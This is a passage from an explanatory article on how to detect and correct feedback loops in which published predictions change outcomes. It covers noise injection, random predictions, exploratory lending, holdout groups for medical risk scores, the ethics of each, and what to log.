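For instance, the engineers might raise half the scores by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1. If the next day's scores average 0.04 higher in the first group, β is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. Comparing the groups' outcomes instead of their later scores would give the effect of predictions on outcomes, which is the β in Hardt's model of retraining.

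The standard error of β̂ is roughly the natural standard deviation of the next predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. With 100,000 cases, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a natural standard deviation of 1, it is 0.032. The next prediction can usually be estimated well from the current one, so Wager and colleagues subtract that estimate first. If that halves the natural standard deviation, the standard error also halves, to 0.016.

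When feedback follows a curve or jumps at a cutoff, the engineers fit a curve to the differences between nearby published predictions. These differences show where feedback rises or jumps but not its overall level, so if publishing predictions raised every later prediction by the same amount, the engineers could not detect it from the noise.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on a search engine's classifier in a simulation, without adding noise to the live system. They fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 logged records and simulated five periods of feedback on the other half, using half a dozen rules that increased certain features after a positive prediction. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, which would typically move a prediction of 20% to between 18% and 22%.

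The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, including a jump at 50%, where the researchers had set the method to check for one. The rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the prediction, which made the test harder. But because the researchers wrote the rules themselves, the pilot does not show whether the real classifier had any feedback.

Noise also makes predictions slightly worse. In the linear model, ignoring feedback adds an average squared error of β²M, where M is the average squared prediction. Estimating β and correcting for it instead adds

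Var(β̂) × M + (variance of the noise).

More noise shrinks the first term and increases the second. Wager and colleagues leave open how much noise is best, but their formulas give the best amount in simple cases. With 100,000 cases, M = 4 and natural variation of 0.5, the best standard deviation for the noise is about 0.056, and the total loss is about 0.006. Ignoring feedback would cause a larger loss if β were above 0.04.

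### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences*, by Gower-Winter and Krempl, sets out a blunter test that an organisation can run before it has trained a model. For each case, a coin flip decides whether the prediction is yes or no. The organisation then compares the outcomes of the two groups with a chi-squared test. If the true outcome rates are a and b, the paper's formula for the number of cases in each group is

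N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.841 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 30% and 35%, a + b is 0.65, so the top bracket is 1.3 − 0.4225 = 0.8775 and the bottom one is 0.005. That gives N = 3.841 × 175.5, or about 674 cases per group.

With 674 cases, however, the test would detect the effect only about half the time. The formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the cutoff, and chance puts the actual statistic below its expected value about as often as above. A standard power calculation for an 80% chance of detection roughly doubles the number:

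| Outcome rates | Cases per group, paper's formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 46 | 94 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,380 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 |

An organisation that could collect only 100 cases per group would have a 50% chance of detecting an effect of about 13 percentage points. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given budget.

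Most of the tests used six ordinary datasets, covering subjects such as breast cancer, loans and Titanic passengers, with simulated effects added. These tests check the formulas but cannot show how common such effects are. The test for a real effect used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position served as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

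The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's section. Discarding most of the records without clicks raised the detection rate from 5% to 23% in samples of 1,000, but the website would still have to collect those records first. A shirt's position on a page is also not really a prediction about the shopper, so this is indirect evidence about predictions.

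The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a prediction of "high risk" raised the outcome rate from 30% to 40% for half of the people and lowered it to 20% for the rest, the average would still be 30%, and collecting more cases would not help the test detect the effect. According to the paper, the test can establish an effect but cannot rule one out.

Random predictions are also much more disruptive than small noise. A shop can show its shirts in random order, but a hospital could hardly give doctors random predictions about which patients are dying. The paper suggests that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all if its effects are subtle, such tests are too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effects.

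### Accepting or checking some cases at random

A lender can keep its predictions accurate and randomise only its lending decisions. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why a fixed cutoff may never correct itself. Many learning algorithms change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If the first cutoff is too strict and the model makes no errors on the people accepted, a lender using such an algorithm never starts accepting anyone it used to reject.

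They illustrate the problem with US credit scores and a bank that breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above some score, fits a model to 10,000 cases, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's lending decisions were essentially useless, no matter how much data the bank collected. The decisions still satisfied demographic parity, meaning equal acceptance rates across groups, so checking those rates would not have revealed the problem.

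Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the bank can learn the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance and the bank weights the results by those chances. The chances need not be equal, so the bank can accept everyone it expects to repay and give the others a small chance. It could even use a fixed rule, such as accepting every twentieth applicant below the cutoff, though staff who knew the rule could reorder the queue to favour an applicant.

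The earlier lender made 600 loans and 540 were repaid, so the repayment rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Suppose the lender also accepts a random 5% of the 400 applicants it would reject, and 12 of those 20 repay. Each of the 20 represents 20 applicants, so about 240 of the 400 would have repaid. The estimated overall repayment rate is then 78%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

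If the lender breaks even at 70%, each repaid loan earns 0.3 units and each default costs 0.7. The ordinary loans earn 120 units and the 20 random ones lose 2, so the random loans reduce profit by less than 2%. Accepting only 1% at random would be cheaper, but four loans would then represent 400 people, and the margin of error would grow to about 19 points.

Random inspections cost less than random loans because an inspection that finds nothing wastes only a visit. However, a city still needs repeat visits to correct for what its inspectors miss.

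### Groups for whom nobody uses the model

A medical risk score is meant to change patients' care, which makes the score hard to update. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines "naive updating", in which a hospital refits a score on patients whose care the old score influenced. In one example, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer of those patients are admitted, and the next score underestimates the drug's risk.

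Suppose 30% of patients who stay on the drug need emergency admission, against 10% of those who stop. Doctors take a share of patients off it equal to 2.5 times the score. The hospital then fits the next score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions:

| Score in use | Patients taken off the drug | Admission rate, which becomes the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 15% | 38% | 22.5% |
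| 22.5% | 56% | 18.75% |
| 20% (the limit) | 50% | 20% |

At the limit, the score predicts admissions perfectly, but half of the patients still take a drug that triples their risk, and the first score protected more of them. Liley and colleagues prove that successive scores swing above and below a fixed point whenever higher scores bring stronger interventions that lower the risk. The swings die out if doctors respond mildly, but if they respond sharply enough, the scores end up alternating between two values, like the forecasts in the school tutoring example.

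They also show that a hospital can improve its fitting method and still see worse measured performance, because the old score has changed the outcomes. The hospital might then reject a better score.

A simple remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors give these patients ordinary care, and the hospital fits the next version of the score to their records. The new score then estimates risk under ordinary care, which doctors need to know before deciding whether to do more. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

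The group should be large enough to train a good score but no larger, since its members go without one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost for N patients, n of them held out, as

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n patients. Suppose each held-out patient adds a cost of k, and errors in the score cost each of the others c/n. For a small holdout group, the added cost is about kn + cN/n, which is lowest at n = √(cN/k). A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout group only twice as large.

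Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies over time as the true risks change. Under their assumptions, the extra loss from never updating or updating naively grows at least in proportion to the population. With well-chosen holdout groups and update times, it grows only as the two-thirds power of the population.

The main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The example covers 400,000 pregnancies over five years, with aspirin given to the 10% of women at highest predicted risk. The best size for the holdout group is about 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little.

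These figures are only illustrative. The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they estimated the score's accuracy from synthetic records. They also say that aspirin reduces the risk by 37%, but their cost formula uses a 63% reduction.

### Evaluating a score when patients receive treatment

A hospital may want to test a risk score without withholding it. Many hospitals phone discharged patients to prevent readmissions, and they often call only those whose risk score is above a fixed cutoff, so the called and uncalled patients have no scores in common. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers two ways to get records of high-risk patients who weren't called. The hospital can pause the calls, which leaves a team without work, or it can make the same number of calls to randomly chosen patients.

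A trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, an academic medical centre, assigned calls at random. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the index already in use. The standard analysis uses only patients who received no call, and it needed a sample of over 1,000 patients for 80% power.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens also use the patients who received a call, by estimating what would have happened to them without it. Suppose a call cuts a patient's chance of readmission from 30% to 20%. One calculation counts the patient as 0.3 of a readmission, regardless of the actual outcome. The other adds the 0.1 that the call prevented to the actual outcome, so a patient who stayed out of hospital counts as 0.1 of a readmission. They averaged the accuracy estimates from the two calculations and combined the result with the estimate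 from patients who received no call. This gave 80% power with only 200 patients.

The saving depends on how well the hospital can estimate each patient's risk and the effect of the call. The first calculation partly replaces real outcomes with a model's estimates, which could bias the comparison towards any tested score that makes the same errors as the model. The 80% figure also comes from resampling one trial, so other hospitals may need more patients.

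This control group shows what happens to patients without the phone call, not what happens without the score, as a holdout set would. If doctors saw a patient's score and responded in some other way, the control group's records would include the effect of that response.

### Objections and replies

Held-out patients lose help that the hospital could have given them. In the pre-eclampsia example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that about 2.2% of pregnancies would develop the condition without the score, or 8,800 cases in 400,000 pregnancies. They expect 8,172 cases if the hospital uses the score and keeps a holdout group. By these estimates, the score prevents about 630 cases, but the held-out women have about 17 more cases than if the score had been used for them too. But the researchers argue that without a holdout group, the errors of an outdated or biased score would affect every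 patient.

That reply compares totals, but it does not help the 17 women, and most of the benefit goes to patients in the next period. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout set is impossible where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They think it is easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate. The objection is also weaker when help is scarce. The Michigan trial did not require fewer phone calls, and the university's review board classed it as quality improvement and waived consent.

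Random decisions can also do harm when they are wrong. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan suffers losses that the lender's profit figures don't include. The lender can make these loans small or exclude the riskiest applicants, but then it learns nothing about large loans or the people it excludes. When engineers add noise, Wager and colleagues suggest choosing its distribution based on the kind of harm it does. If only the largest change matters, engineers can add or subtract the same small amount every time.

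A sample that is large enough overall may contain very few people from a small group. If 1% of the women in the pre-eclampsia example belonged to a minority with different risks, the holdout group would include about 103 of them, with two or three cases of the condition. The hospital could instead hold out 20% of that minority, or 800 women with about 18 cases, and give them less weight in the overall estimates. But the minority would then bear much more of the burden of being held out. Combining holdout groups from several updates would spread that burden, although old records become less useful as risks change.

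People may also behave differently once they know about the experiment. Doctors who have used a score for years may learn which patients it flags and treat held-out patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each doctor only held-out patients or only scored ones. Another option is to give held-out patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which kind of score they are seeing. Assigning whole practices means the hospital needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

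Patients can also respond to being scored. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because high-risk patients get more follow-up care. If held-out patients know that nobody will score them, they have no reason to exaggerate. A model trained on their honest answers would then overestimate the risk of patients who do exaggerate. The hospital could avoid this by not telling patients their group until after the interview, but it would need to explain the arrangement when it asks for consent.

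### What to log

None of these methods works if the organisation fails to record what it did. For every case, the log should include:

- The prediction as the model calculated it and as people saw it, including any noise.
- The version of the model, and whether the case was in a holdout group.
- The propensity at the time of the decision, including for cases that the system did not show, check or accept.
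- The effort: how long someone looked, who it was and what tools they used.
- Who or what supplied the label, and whether that person had already seen the prediction.
- Blanks as well as finds, with separate codes for "checked and found nothing" and "not checked".
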